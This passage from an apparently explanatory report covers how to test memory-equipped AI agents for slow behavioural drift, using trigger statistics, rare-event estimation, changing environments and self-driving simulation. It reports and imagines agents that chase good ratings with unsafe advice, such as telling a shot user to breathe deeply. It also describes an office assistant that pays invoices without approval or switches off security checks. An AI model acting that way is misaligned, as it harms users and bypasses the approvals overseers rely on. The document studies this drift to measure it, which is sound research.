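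The 100-round experiment is the study's dynamic setting. In the static setting, the researchers wrote the memories themselves for 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the agent receives three successful and three failed experiences, followed by one test query. In one medical case, the agent told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths, because reassurance had earned good ratings before. Across the seven models, the average rate of unsafe responses was 71.8 percent with the memories and zero without them. Telling the agents to treat their memories only as references reduced the rate to 51.4 percent.

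The static setting shows that six experiences can be enough to change an agent's behaviour. Like the generated memories from Xie and colleagues, it can't show how often a deployed agent would have such experiences.

*Hippo* (2026) traces another case back to a single memory, though it concerns accuracy and not values. An agent had to find software projects with more than 100 stars, and the right answer was that there were none. The agent stored a lesson to give this answer whenever no project passed the threshold. On three related tasks, it retrieved the lesson and again answered that there were none, although suitable projects existed. It failed all eight attempts at each task. A later version of the software stored a lesson about how to sort and check the projects, and the agent succeeded in every attempt. The developers had changed two things about how the software wrote lessons, so the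 comparison doesn't show which change fixed the problem.

### The chance of meeting a trigger

A rare trigger is an infrequent event that can start a lasting change in an agent. Suppose that once in 5,000 sessions, a supplier threatens to cancel an order over a late payment, the office assistant pays without asking, and the user praises it warmly. If the sessions are independent, the chance of at least one such trigger in n sessions is

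1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^n

This gives a 51 percent chance of at least one trigger in the full 3,600 sessions and a 9.5 percent chance in a run of 500. About half of the assistants in real use would meet the trigger within 180 days, but more than nine in ten laboratory runs would not contain it. Even ten runs of 500 sessions would have a 37 percent chance of not containing it at all.

A run without the trigger does set an upper limit on how common it is. If the trigger has a rate of p per session, the chance of seeing none in n sessions is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a rate of p with 95 percent confidence, the laboratory needs enough sessions to bring this chance down to 5 percent:

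(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The last step works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 5,000 therefore takes about 15,000 sessions without a trigger, or more than four full deployments. After 500 such sessions, researchers can only conclude that the rate is probably below 1 in 167, a bound about 30 times the real rate. Similar arithmetic limits what researchers can conclude about self-driving cars from crash-free miles and what they can detect by replaying conversations.

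*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) sums up the problem as "zero is not a rate". In one of its examples, a version of OpenAI's o4-mini showed no misgrading in 2,800 attempts, but by the 3/p rule, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 930.

The rule needs independent trials, and sessions of the same assistant are not independent once a trigger has changed it. Researchers therefore have to count whole runs to put an upper limit on the percentage of deployments that end in a collapse. Showing that fewer than 1 percent do would require about 300 full runs without a collapse. At 36 hours each, those runs would take 450 days if done one after another.

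### Making the trigger more common

Oversampling makes a rare event more frequent in the laboratory than in the world. If the laboratory raises the trigger's rate from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100, a run of 500 sessions contains five triggers on average instead of 0.1. The laboratory then has to correct for the difference. The usual method gives each history an importance weight:

weight = chance of the history in the real deployment / chance of the history in the laboratory

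For a history of 500 sessions with k triggers, a real rate p and a laboratory rate q, this is

weight = (p/q)^k × [(1 − p)/(1 − q)]^(500 − k)

With p = 1/5,000 and q = 1/100, each trigger multiplies the weight by 0.02, and each session without a trigger multiplies it by about 1.0099. Over 500 sessions without a trigger, the weight grows by a factor of about 138.

| Triggers in the history | Percentage of laboratory runs | Percentage of real 500-session periods | Weight |
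|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 90.5 | 138 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 9.1 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 0.45 | 0.054 |
| 5 | 17.6 | 0.000007 | 0.0000004 |

The weighted results are correct on average over very many runs, but with a realistic number of runs they depend almost entirely on the few that have zero or one trigger. If the laboratory does 100 runs, there is a 52 percent chance that every run contains at least one trigger, although nine out of ten real 500-session periods contain none. The runs with five triggers, which took much of the laboratory's effort, have almost no effect on the results.

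Statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size, the number of unweighted runs that would give about the same precision. For these weights, 1,000 runs have an effective sample size of about 8. Longer histories make the problem far worse. Over 3,600 sessions, a history without triggers would have a weight of about 2.5 quadrillion, and the laboratory would almost never produce such a history.

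The same difficulty arises when a model writes text, because a response's weight is the product of the ratios for its tokens. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, explain that modest differences at each step can multiply into extremely uneven weights. They also warn that the weights can look well behaved simply because the sample contains none of the histories with very large weights.

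Oversampling less would help. If the laboratory raised the trigger rate only to 1 in 500, a run would contain one trigger on average, and 1,000 runs would have an effective sample size of about 440. But this only works for short runs, because over 3,600 sessions the real rate already produces 0.72 triggers on average, which leaves little room to raise it.

### One trigger at a chosen time

A better method is to insert one trigger and measure what it changes. The laboratory could run the office assistant to session 1,800, make two copies of its memory store, email and calendar, and continue a separate run from each. In the next session, the assistant in one run pays the impatient supplier and receives praise, while the assistant in the other has an ordinary session. Both runs then continue with the same planned requests, and the laboratory compares how many test invoices each assistant pays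 without asking. If a difference in that number disappears after 50 sessions, the trigger had only a passing effect, but if it remains at session 3,600, the trigger caused drift.

The timing probably matters. An early trigger has more time to influence later sessions, and it enters a memory store with few other examples. The laboratory should therefore repeat the comparison at several points. If Δ(t) is the trigger's effect on final drift when it occurs in session t, the expected effect over the whole deployment is approximately

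p × [Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(3,600)]

The expected increase is the expected number of triggers multiplied by their average effect. If the expected number is 0.72 and a trigger raises unapproved payments by 30 percentage points on average, the expected increase is 0.72 × 30 = 21.6 points.

The formula adds up the effects of multiple triggers, and about 16 percent of real deployments would have two or more. If the first trigger instead causes the whole change and later ones add nothing, the expected increase is 30 points times the chance of at least one trigger, or 15.4 points. Inserting two triggers in some runs would show which assumption is more accurate. The average also doesn't show how much the effect would vary between customers, since about half of the assistants would not change at all and most of the others would change by about 30 points.

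Researchers also need to know how often the trigger occurs in real use, and they have to get that rate from usage records. If it occurs in 1 in 5,000 sessions, finding ten examples takes about 50,000 logged sessions. With ten examples, the estimated rate has a relative standard error of about 32 percent, and any error in the rate carries over directly to the estimated drift.

*The Memory Trap* (2026) shows how to insert a single experience. An agent first completes a scripted, harmless task that encourages a preference suited to that task, such as a way of cleaning up files. In a new session, it receives either the original transcript or a note the same model wrote about it, along with a task where the memory shouldn't matter, such as changing a payment. The researchers check whether the agent takes an irreversible action without asking the user or running a check that would reveal a problem.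 If it behaves more harmfully than an agent with no memory, it has applied its experience too broadly.

That design loads the memory automatically, so it leaves out the chance that a deployed agent fails to store or retrieve the experience. For the office assistant, the laboratory should insert the event itself and leave storage and retrieval to the memory system.

### When the rare becomes routine

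Inserting one trigger at a time also keeps the agent from learning that triggers are common, a problem that importance weights can't solve. At a rate of 1 in 100, the office assistant would meet 36 triggers in 3,600 sessions instead of 0.72. An agent with a memory might reasonably conclude that suppliers often threaten to cancel orders and that the user usually likes it to pay at once. The experiment would then measure how an assistant adapts to a common situation rather than a rare one.

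The memory system can strengthen this effect. If each search returns ten entries, a search for late payments in the real deployment might return one entry about the unusual payment and nine about ordinary ones. In the laboratory, all ten could be about unusual payments. If the assistant summarises its experience, it is also much more likely to turn 36 similar events into a general rule than a single event.

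Repetition could instead make the assistant more careful. After the tenth threatening email, it might warn the user about fraud or treat the situation as a test. Simulated users may also change if they have memories. A user who would have praised one quick payment might begin to worry when the assistant makes one every few days.

Researchers can't work out the effect of one trigger by dividing the drift in a lab run with many triggers by the number of triggers. Suppose the first two triggers have no effect, the third raises unapproved payments by 40 points, and later ones add nothing. A run with five triggers then shows 40 points of drift, or 8 per trigger. Multiplying 8 by the 0.1 triggers expected in 500 real sessions gives an estimate of 0.8 points. But three or more triggers occur in only about 0.015 percent of real 500-session periods, so the true expected drift is about 0.006 points,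 and the estimate is about 130 times too high. If the first trigger caused all 40 points instead, the same calculation would give about a fifth of the true expected drift.

Repeated triggers are still worth testing when they could realistically occur together. For example, a supplier in financial trouble might send several threats in a month. Researchers should insert such triggers as a cluster and estimate how often such clusters happen.

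### Estimating rare outputs

Researchers have made much more progress on the related problem of estimating how often a model produces a rare output, such as a harmful answer. According to Yang and colleagues, using direct sampling to estimate a rate of one in a billion with a standard error of 10 percent takes about 100 billion samples. Several methods from 2026 require fewer samples.

Rates of rare harmful outputs can be estimated by sampling from a less safe version of the model and reweighting the results. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates this version by shifting the model's internal activity. The method can estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

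In iterative unalignment, Yang and colleagues change the model's weights instead. They train a copy of the model to produce the rare output more often, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. They tested this on small models, mostly by estimating how often a particular token appears in a response. For outputs rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling in their most verifiable tests, even with training included. With 128 samples, its estimates for such outputs were typically within a factor of about 15 of the true rate in 95 percent of repeated trials. For more common outputs, direct sampling can be more efficient because it needs no training. When the output had to contain three particular words in order, the method was only 35 times as efficient as direct sampling for the rarest combination, and less efficient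 for the two most common ones.

Weighted ensemble sampling, which Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, works without altering the model. They start many responses at once, pause them at intervals, and group the unfinished responses by how likely each seems to lead to the rare output. Promising responses get more copies, which share the original's weight, and unpromising ones get fewer. For example, a response with a weight of 0.01 might become ten copies with a weight of 0.001 each. At the end, the total weight of the responses that contain the rare output gives an estimate of its probability, which is correct on average.

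On a task where about 1 in 81,000 stories was toxic, the method's best settings were about twice as efficient as direct sampling. Grouping the responses by a toxicity score alone made it less than half as efficient. These comparisons are approximate because the reference rate came from only about 13 toxic stories in a million samples. The method's samples remain usable if researchers later widen their definition of a toxic story. When Liu and colleagues did this, most versions of their method gave estimates within about 2 percent of the new reference rate, while two methods that steer the model toward the original definition gave estimates about 60 percent too low.

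Reichherzer and colleagues measure how well fine-tuning has suppressed a failure. Their main example is a model fine-tuned to compare secret codes in a way that doesn't leak information through timing. Their method, Amplify-Locate-Estimate, has three steps:

1. **Amplify:** Reverse the changes that fine-tuning made to the model's token probabilities, and keep going in that direction until the failure is common.
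2. **Locate:** Find a suitable level of amplification by comparing the model's outputs with the original's, without checking which ones are failures.
3. **Estimate:** Check about 1,000 outputs at that level, and extrapolate back to the failure rate of the real model.

Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate from direct sampling, for rates as low as about 1 in 100,000. Reichherzer and colleagues also tried importance weights on the same outputs. These worked well when the amplified model failed in the same ways as the real one. For one security task, none of the real model's failures appeared in the amplified sample, and the weighted estimate was 1.3 percent of the directly measured rate, compared with 131 percent for extrapolation.

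How researchers score such methods can change which one looks best. In July, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, proposed a score for an estimate p of a true rate q:

loss = ∫ from q to p of (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt

The small number ε keeps the loss finite when a method estimates a rate of zero. Such estimates made some earlier scores infinite. The number α sets how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. Ignoring ε, the loss for an estimate ten times too low is the same as for one ten times too high when α is 1.5, and 4.8 times as large when α is 2. In tests on very small models, a new method by Parulekar and Liu generally did best when both kinds of error counted about equally. An older method that tended to overestimate did best when underestimates counted more. Methods that searched for inputs that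 produce the rarest outputs often found none and estimated a rate of zero.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) looks for rare inputs rather than rare responses to a fixed input. Starting from random prompts, the method repeatedly keeps those that produce the most extreme behaviour and searches for similar ones. If each of five stages keeps the top tenth, the last group represents 1 in 100,000 prompts. With as few as 200 evaluations, the method found prompts that led to extremely long responses and estimated the probability of such prompts. But that probability applies only to the artificial prompts the method generates, and Eshra and colleagues say it doesn't estimate how often the behaviour would occur in deployment.

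All these methods study rare outputs of a fixed model, which stays the same after a harmful answer. But a rare experience that causes drift changes the agent before its next session, so researchers have to follow what happens afterwards.

In principle, researchers could treat a whole deployment as one long output and estimate how often the assistant ends up paying without asking. But at 2,000 tokens per session, 3,600 sessions would contain 7.2 million tokens, and Yang and colleagues tested outputs of at most 50 tokens. Computing importance weights would also require the probability of everything users and suppliers write, which nobody knows.

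Weighted ensemble sampling seems easier to adapt. A laboratory could copy the assistants that seem closest to drifting and run fewer copies of the stable ones, weighting the results to keep the final estimate correct. This would help if drift built up through several warning signs. It would help little with a collapse like the one after the refund, because no assistant would look closer to collapse than the others until the event happened.

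### Triggers that nobody has listed

A laboratory can only insert triggers that somebody has thought of. In the refund experiment, researchers found the trigger by reading the logs after the agent had changed. A list written beforehand might easily have included fraud and angry customers but not a generous refund followed by a good rating.

A developer can at least use real logs to estimate how often kinds of event missing from the list occur. Under the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next event is of a new kind is about the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of events observed. Suppose the developer sorts the unusual incidents from 50,000 sessions into kinds, and 40 kinds appear only once. The chance that the next session contains a new kind is then about 40 in 50,000, or 1 in 1,250. At that rate, one user's 3,600 sessions would include, on average, nearly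 three incidents of kinds the developer had never recorded. The estimate can't show whether any of them would change the assistant.

The laboratory should therefore leave some long runs free of inserted triggers and save a copy of the assistant every 100 sessions. If its behaviour suddenly changes, the researchers can go back to the last copy from before the change and repeat the next 100 sessions with one suspicious event removed at a time. If removing an event consistently prevents the change, they can add that event to the list. This method still depends on the simulated users and suppliers doing something unexpected, and more runs won't reveal a kind of event that the generator writing their messages never produces.

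## Slow change in the world around the agent

Prices, software and rules change over 180 days, and a laboratory test that leaves out the waiting time misses most of these changes. Researchers call this non-stationarity. It can make an agent less accurate and might also change what the agent favours or refuses. The examples below are hypothetical cases for the office assistant.

| What changes | Loss of accuracy | Possible change in values |
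|---|---|---|
| Tools and interfaces | A renamed command fails | The approval tool breaks for a month, and the assistant gets used to paying without it |
| Codebases | A script calls a deleted function | An update makes a security check slow, and the assistant makes a habit of switching it off |
| Prices | It quotes last year's fees | More invoices pass the €100 approval limit, the user tires of the questions, and the assistant asks less |
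| News | It misses a bank's closure | Reports of invoice fraud make it suspicious of every new supplier |
| Staff | It writes to someone who has left | A new manager rewards speed where the old one rewarded care |
| Policies | It applies an old travel allowance | After several rules are relaxed, it treats the others as optional |
| Social norms | It uses an outdated form of address | It keeps sending emails in the user's name after people have come to expect disclosure |

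News could have this effect even if nobody is trying to influence the assistant. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) compares a model's stated beliefs and actions before and after it takes in new material, whether through ordinary reading and research or through deliberate persuasion.

The assistant can go wrong by staying the same while social norms change. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) gives the example of a model trained mainly on text from before the COVID-19 pandemic, which could repeat outdated assumptions about remote work. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) addresses which preferences an AI should follow when people's moral views change over time. Researchers need to decide this before they can score a laboratory run. If the company raises the approval limit to €500 in May, paying €300 without asking follows the new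 rule, even though it would have broken the rule in March. The planned history should therefore specify the right behaviour for each date.

Tools can change quickly. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied MCP servers, programs that offer tools to agents through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. In weekly tests over three months, the share of remote servers that worked fell from 72.7 to 52.0 percent. In a separate set of 515 servers, developers had modified or dropped 54.6 percent of the original tools by the latest version. Staying on one version doesn't fully prevent changes in a tool's behavior. *ProbeID* (2026) found that 4 of 59 tools behaved differently after 24 hours, though three of the four belonged to a weather service, whose results naturally vary.

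### The world's speed and the agent's speed

*Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Ding and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes how fast the environment changes from how often the agent updates its behaviour. The paper criticises experiments in which the environment changes once per attempt, because the real world changes whether or not the agent acts. In its example, a robot has ten seconds to learn to reach a moving box. With ten attempts and one second of training after each, the robot learns where the box is going but may not learn to reach it. With four attempts and three seconds of training after each, it learns to reach the box but has less information about where the box will be.

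A shortened run changes this balance because the agent gets many more sessions for each day of change in the world. Suppose that one number describes how much caution people in the office expect with payments. It moves 0.1 units a day, and in each session the assistant corrects 2 percent of the gap between its behaviour and what people expect. The gap stops growing when each correction equals the world's movement since the last one:

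0.02 × lag = 0.1 / sessions per day

With 20 sessions a day, the world moves 0.005 units per session, so the lag settles at 0.005 / 0.02 = 0.25. The table compares this with three versions of the 36-hour rerun, each with the full 3,600 sessions.

| Run | Sessions per day | World's movement per day | Steady lag | World's total movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real deployment | 20 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 18 |
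| Rerun, world at calendar speed | 2,400 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.15 |
| Rerun, frozen world | 2,400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rerun, world 120 times faster | 2,400 | 12 | 0.25 | 18 |

The second and third runs would miss nearly all of the assistant's drift if that drift comes from being slightly out of date. For example, users might get annoyed at this, and the assistant might remember their complaints. Speeding up the world by the same factor as the sessions restores the assistant's lag behind the world.

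This works only if the laboratory runs all the sessions. If it runs only 432 and still moves the world by 18 units, the world moves about 0.042 units per session and the lag approaches 2.1, more than eight times too large. To keep the lag at 0.25, the laboratory would have to stop after about 22 days' worth of change. Merging fine-tuning updates causes the same problem. If the assistant learns only from nightly training, merging ten nights into one update means the world moves ten times as far between corrections.

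### Falling behind together

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, apply a similar calculation to values. In their model, social norms move at a steady speed v. The user adapts to them at rate w, and the assistant learns the user's values at rate λ. But the assistant's picture of the user is always slightly old, and it pulls the user back toward that picture with strength α. The lags settle at

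user's lag behind the norms = v × (α + λ) / (λ × w)

assistant's lag behind the user = v / λ

With the paper's default settings (v = 0.002, w = 0.05, λ = 0.1 and α = 0.1), the user is 0.08 units behind the norms, twice as far as without the assistant's influence, but the assistant is only 0.02 behind the user. If α rises to 0.5, the user's lag triples to 0.24, while the assistant stays 0.02 behind the user. The user and assistant can therefore agree almost completely while both fall further behind everyone else.

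A sudden change can make this worse. When Tomašev and colleagues simulated an extreme shift in norms, people under weak influence recovered quickly. People under strong influence did not realign with the new norms and kept using their assistants, because people in the model judge an assistant only by how well it matches their own values.

These results follow from the chosen equations, not from observations of people. The model also treats fitting current norms as a benefit, although the paper acknowledges that resisting social change is sometimes morally necessary. The calculation is still a useful warning that a drift experiment comparing the assistant only with its simulated user would measure the 0.02 but not the 0.08.

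### Changing the world too fast

A large lag can also cause a failure that would not happen if the change were slower. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues call this rate-induced tipping in *Tipping points in open systems* (2011). In their simplest model, the lag is again the speed of change divided by the rate of correction. They add a tipping radius, the largest lag at which the system can still follow the change.

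Suppose that users correct the office assistant as long as it lags less than 1 unit behind what they expect, but give up on it beyond that, so it stops adapting. In the real deployment, the lag never exceeds 0.25, so the assistant keeps up indefinitely. In the run with 432 sessions and 18 units of change, the lag passes 1 in the 33rd session, which represents day 14. The laboratory run would show an early collapse that no customer would see, although the world changes by the same total amount in both cases.

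Ashwin and colleagues also give an example without a fixed radius. Let y be the system's position relative to the moving world, r the world's speed and μ a positive constant:

dy/dt = r + y² − μ

If r is less than μ, the system can settle at y = −√(μ − r), where the movement and the pull back balance. If r is greater than μ, the movement always exceeds the pull back, which is at most μ whatever the lag. The right-hand side is then always positive, so y keeps growing wherever it starts.

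Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues (2023), in *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems*, picture a ball in a valley next to a hill. If the landscape shifts slowly, the ball stays in the valley. If it shifts the same distance quickly, the hilltop passes under the ball and the ball rolls down the other side. Reversing a change too quickly can also cause tipping, so a laboratory that suddenly restores the original world to see whether an agent recovers might cause a new failure.

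Testing the agent in a series of worlds, each held fixed, would not reveal the problem. *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026) describes the same effect for systems that change in steps, as an agent does from session to session. Such a system can be stable at every fixed setting and still tip if the setting changes too fast between steps.

Ritchie and colleagues give an ecosystem, an ocean current and a power grid as examples, so how often agents tip in this way is an open question. A laboratory can check a suspicious failure by repeating the same changes with twice as many sessions between them. If the failure disappears, the speed of the changes probably caused it.

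### Putting change back

A laboratory can add change to a shortened run in four ways.

| Method | Possible speed | Reacts to the agent? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted changes | Any | If the laboratory builds it in | Somebody has to invent them |
| A codebase's real history | Any | Usually not | Covers only software |
| A dated archive | Any | No | The model may know what happens next |
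| Live feeds | Calendar speed | Usually not | Nobody can repeat the run |

Scripted changes give researchers the most control. The model replacement in AgingBench is one example. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces 26 changes to rules, permissions, tools and other features of 18 simulated workplaces. An agent does 16 to 32 tasks in each workplace, such as booking train tickets or scheduling medical appointments. It gets no notice of the changes, and a limited budget keeps it from rechecking everything before each task. Each of 20 models did the tasks twice, once keeping its memory and once with its memory cleared after every task.

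Memory helped a lot, raising the score of the best model, Gemini-4-Argon, from 26 to 81 out of 100. But no model had recorded more than 38 percent of the necessary updates after the first task that a change affected. In 487 cases where an agent's notes had been right before the change, the notes contained an average of 21 percent of the new information after the first affected task and 65 percent after the fourth. They kept about 90 percent of the old information that was still true, so the main problem was failing to add new information, not losing old information.

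This is close to the simple lag model. An agent that corrected 23 percent of the gap per task would reach 23 percent after one task and 65 percent after four. The match may be partly luck, because the figures average over many models and depend on when the tasks reveal each change. The benchmark measures knowledge and success, not values, but an agent with outdated notes about permissions could easily do something it is no longer allowed to do.

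Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Stay Still*, had a model rewrite an online shop in three stages. The model added features, then shortcuts between existing ones, and finally removed some tools. Repeating this 50 times produced 3,000 tasks and 200 versions of the shop, including the originals. The table shows the average percentage of each task's stages that agents completed.

| Model | Original | Features added | Shortcuts added | Tools removed |
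|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 56 | 65 | 77 | 45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49 | 46 | 62 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 53 | 52 | 49 | 46 |
| Qwen3-235B | 59 | 63 | 46 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 57 | 54 | 45 |

After the removals, GPT-5 made 20.6 tool calls per task instead of 8.1, partly because it kept retrying tools that no longer worked. When agents received records of their work in earlier versions, most made fewer calls, but their success often fell too. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with the full records and worse with a summary of them, so the effect of a change can depend on how an agent's past work is stored.

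Li and colleagues attribute the differences between versions to the changes, but they generated new tasks for every version, and some of those tasks may have been harder. *TimeWarp* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping the tasks and data the same across six designs of each website.

A scripted change could separate a practical failure from drift in the office assistant. Researchers could break the approval tool on day 60 and repair it on day 90. If the assistant pays without approval on day 75, it may just have had no way to ask. If it still pays without asking on day 120, and a copy whose tool never broke does not, the interruption has probably changed its habits.

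### Replaying real changes

Researchers who use real changes don't have to invent any, but old software often no longer runs. Liu and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 rewrite the tools on 123 servers to imitate the kinds of updates the team had seen. After five rounds, average scores on 201 tasks fell from 7.23 to 6.24 out of 10 for GPT-5.4, but only from 7.15 to 6.77 for Claude Opus 4.6.

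The paper also tested 50 old tool versions that still worked. GPT-5.4 scored 6.63 with those and 7.56 with the current versions. The higher score with the newer tools suggests that real updates don't cause the same problems, though the paper takes the result as confirmation that they do. The agents in the main tests also started every task without memories, so their lower scores show that the rewritten tools were harder to use, not that the agents were stuck in old habits.

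Codebases are easier to replay because developers keep a complete record of their changes. *EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 sequences of changes from the histories of 12 software projects. Each sequence has 5 to 15 changes in their original order. GPT-5.5 completed 49.7 percent of the steps. After each step, the researchers applied the developers' real change instead of the agent's. This keeps one bad edit from spoiling the rest of the sequence, but it removes the consequences of the agent's choices. For example, if an agent switches off a security check in step 3, the check is back on in step 4.

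In another part of the benchmark, agents do up to five versions of the same command-line task. GPT-5.5 solved 62.8 percent of the individual versions and every version of 31.8 percent of the tasks. Xu and colleagues see the lower figure as evidence that agents struggle with continuing change, but it is higher than the roughly 10 percent expected for five versions if success on each were independent. GPT-5.5's failures were concentrated in certain tasks, which may have been hard in every version.

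To simulate an office, researchers could replay a year of a company's email, prices and policies on a simulated clock. This would preserve the real timing of changes, including those that happened at the same time. But like a history planned in advance, the archive doesn't include how people would react to the assistant's mistakes. Archives are therefore best for things the assistant can't affect, such as exchange rates and national news, while simulated users and colleagues provide the reactions.

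### Models that know what happens next

A model may have read about the archived events during training. If the laboratory replays early 2020, the model may already know that remote work is about to become common and accept it from the first session. The run would then show nothing about how the model adapts to a new norm.

Finance researchers have studied this problem because they often test trading strategies on past data. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) describes two ways information from the future can leak into such tests. The model may have learned about later events in training, or a search may return a document from a later date. A laboratory can prevent the second leak by filtering documents by date, but the first is harder to prevent because models sometimes contain information about events after their stated training cutoff.

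*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) presents a way to weaken the influence of remembered market outcomes on a model's answers. The method reduced the average return on past data by 67.1 percent for the most affected of five models. On data from 2025, which the models had not trained on, the three larger models' results changed much less.

Asking the model what it knows is also an unreliable test, as the title of *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) suggests. The paper lists other remedies, including removing company names and training models only on text from before the test period. Changing names works better for a small office's records than for a pandemic, which a model would recognise anyway. Using only events from after the training cutoff is safer, but collecting a 180-day archive of them means waiting at least 180 days after the cutoff.

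### Live feeds and future change

Live feeds, such as the news and weather used in Emergence World, largely avoid this problem because the events haven't happened yet. But a live feed can't be sped up, so a 36-hour rerun would contain only 36 hours of news. Researchers also have to run the versions they want to compare at the same time, because they can't get the same news again.

None of these methods can show how the world will change in the next six months. Even a measured rate of change is hard to project forward. If the share of working servers in the study by Liu and colleagues kept falling by the same number of percentage points each week, 24 percent would still work after 180 days, but if it kept falling by the same proportion, 33 percent would. An office that chooses well-maintained tools would probably lose fewer.

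A laboratory can instead run the same script at several speeds, such as zero (a frozen world), the past year's speed and twice that. In the lag example, doubling the world's speed with the same number of sessions raises the lag from 0.25 to 0.5. If the assistant drifts only at the highest speed, the developer can track how fast the office's tools and rules change and retest the assistant when that rate rises.

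## Simulated driving as a precedent

Developers of self-driving cars have had to replace a very long real-world test with simulation. Fatal crashes are so rare that a car could drive for years without one and still be more dangerous than a human driver. Simulation can present the car with dangerous situations far more often than it would meet them on the road. But estimating real-world risk this way assumes that one encounter doesn't change how the car handles the next, which isn't true of an assistant with a memory.

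### 275 million miles

In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to go to show they were at least as safe. By the 3/p rule used earlier for rare triggers, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95 percent confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

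Kalra and Paddock made similar calculations for injuries, crashes in general, and cars that sometimes fail. The table gives the miles needed for 95 percent confidence. The mileage in the last row also gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement.

| Aim of the test | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than for people, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
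| Measure a rate like people's to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that the rate is 20% lower than for people | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Google's test fleet drove only about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. They recommended adding simulation, accelerated testing and pilot studies, but expected some uncertainty to remain.

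### Four kinds of simulated driving

Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reported in February that its software had driven nearly 200 million miles on roads and billions in simulation. That is at least ten simulated miles for every real one, but simulated miles come in several kinds.

| Kind | What the software does | Closest equivalent for the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
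| Replayed log | Drives through a recorded trip again | A new version handles last month's recorded requests |
| Altered log | Drives a recorded trip with a different route, weather or traffic | The same month, with a threatening email added |
| Reconstructed crash | Takes the place of a driver in a real crash | The assistant takes the place of an employee who paid a fraudulent invoice |
| Generated scene | Drives through a scene that a model has created | A synthetic history |

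A replayed log is the most faithful as long as the software does what the original car did. If it brakes where that car kept going, the recorded drivers behind it won't react. Some simulators that rebuild a scene from recorded images also render the scene badly when the car leaves its original route, because no camera recorded the view from there.

Waymo's latest simulator generates the missing views. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a large collection of videos, so it can also create situations the fleet has never encountered, such as a tornado. Engineers can use it to alter a recorded trip and see whether a car that yielded could safely have gone first.

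Waymo reconstructed fatal collisions between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the one who had to respond. However, this test includes only situations that people handled badly, so it can't reveal situations that people handle easily and the software doesn't.

### The mix of situations

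A car's crash rate depends on how often it meets each kind of situation and how likely it is to crash when it does:

crash rate = m₁c₁ + m₂c₂ + m₃c₃ + …

Here m is the number of encounters per million miles and c is the chance of a crash in each encounter. An invented example with three situations shows why the mix matters:

| Situation | Encounters per million miles | Chance of a crash | Crashes per million miles |
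|---|---|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes normally | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 |
| Another car cuts in sharply | 500 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 |
| A car comes the wrong way | 1 | 1 in 5 | 0.2 |

The total is 0.8 crashes per million miles. A developer who simulated a billion miles of normal braking would find only 0.1 crashes per million miles, an eighth of the true rate. Simulating 1,000 wrong-way encounters would take far less driving and reveal the most dangerous situation. A car would need to drive about a billion ordinary miles to have that many encounters. Developers can use the simulator to estimate the chance of a crash in each situation, but they need data from real roads to know how often each situation occurs.

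The mix matters for real miles too. Waymo estimates that, in the areas where its cars operate, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. An average driver who moved from San Francisco to Phoenix would have 71 percent fewer injury crashes per mile without driving any better.

### Dense reinforcement learning

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues made dangerous situations more common in a simulator while keeping track of how common they really are. The surrounding cars mostly drive like those in recorded traffic, but at selected moments a neural network can make one of them do something dangerous, such as cutting in front of the tested car.

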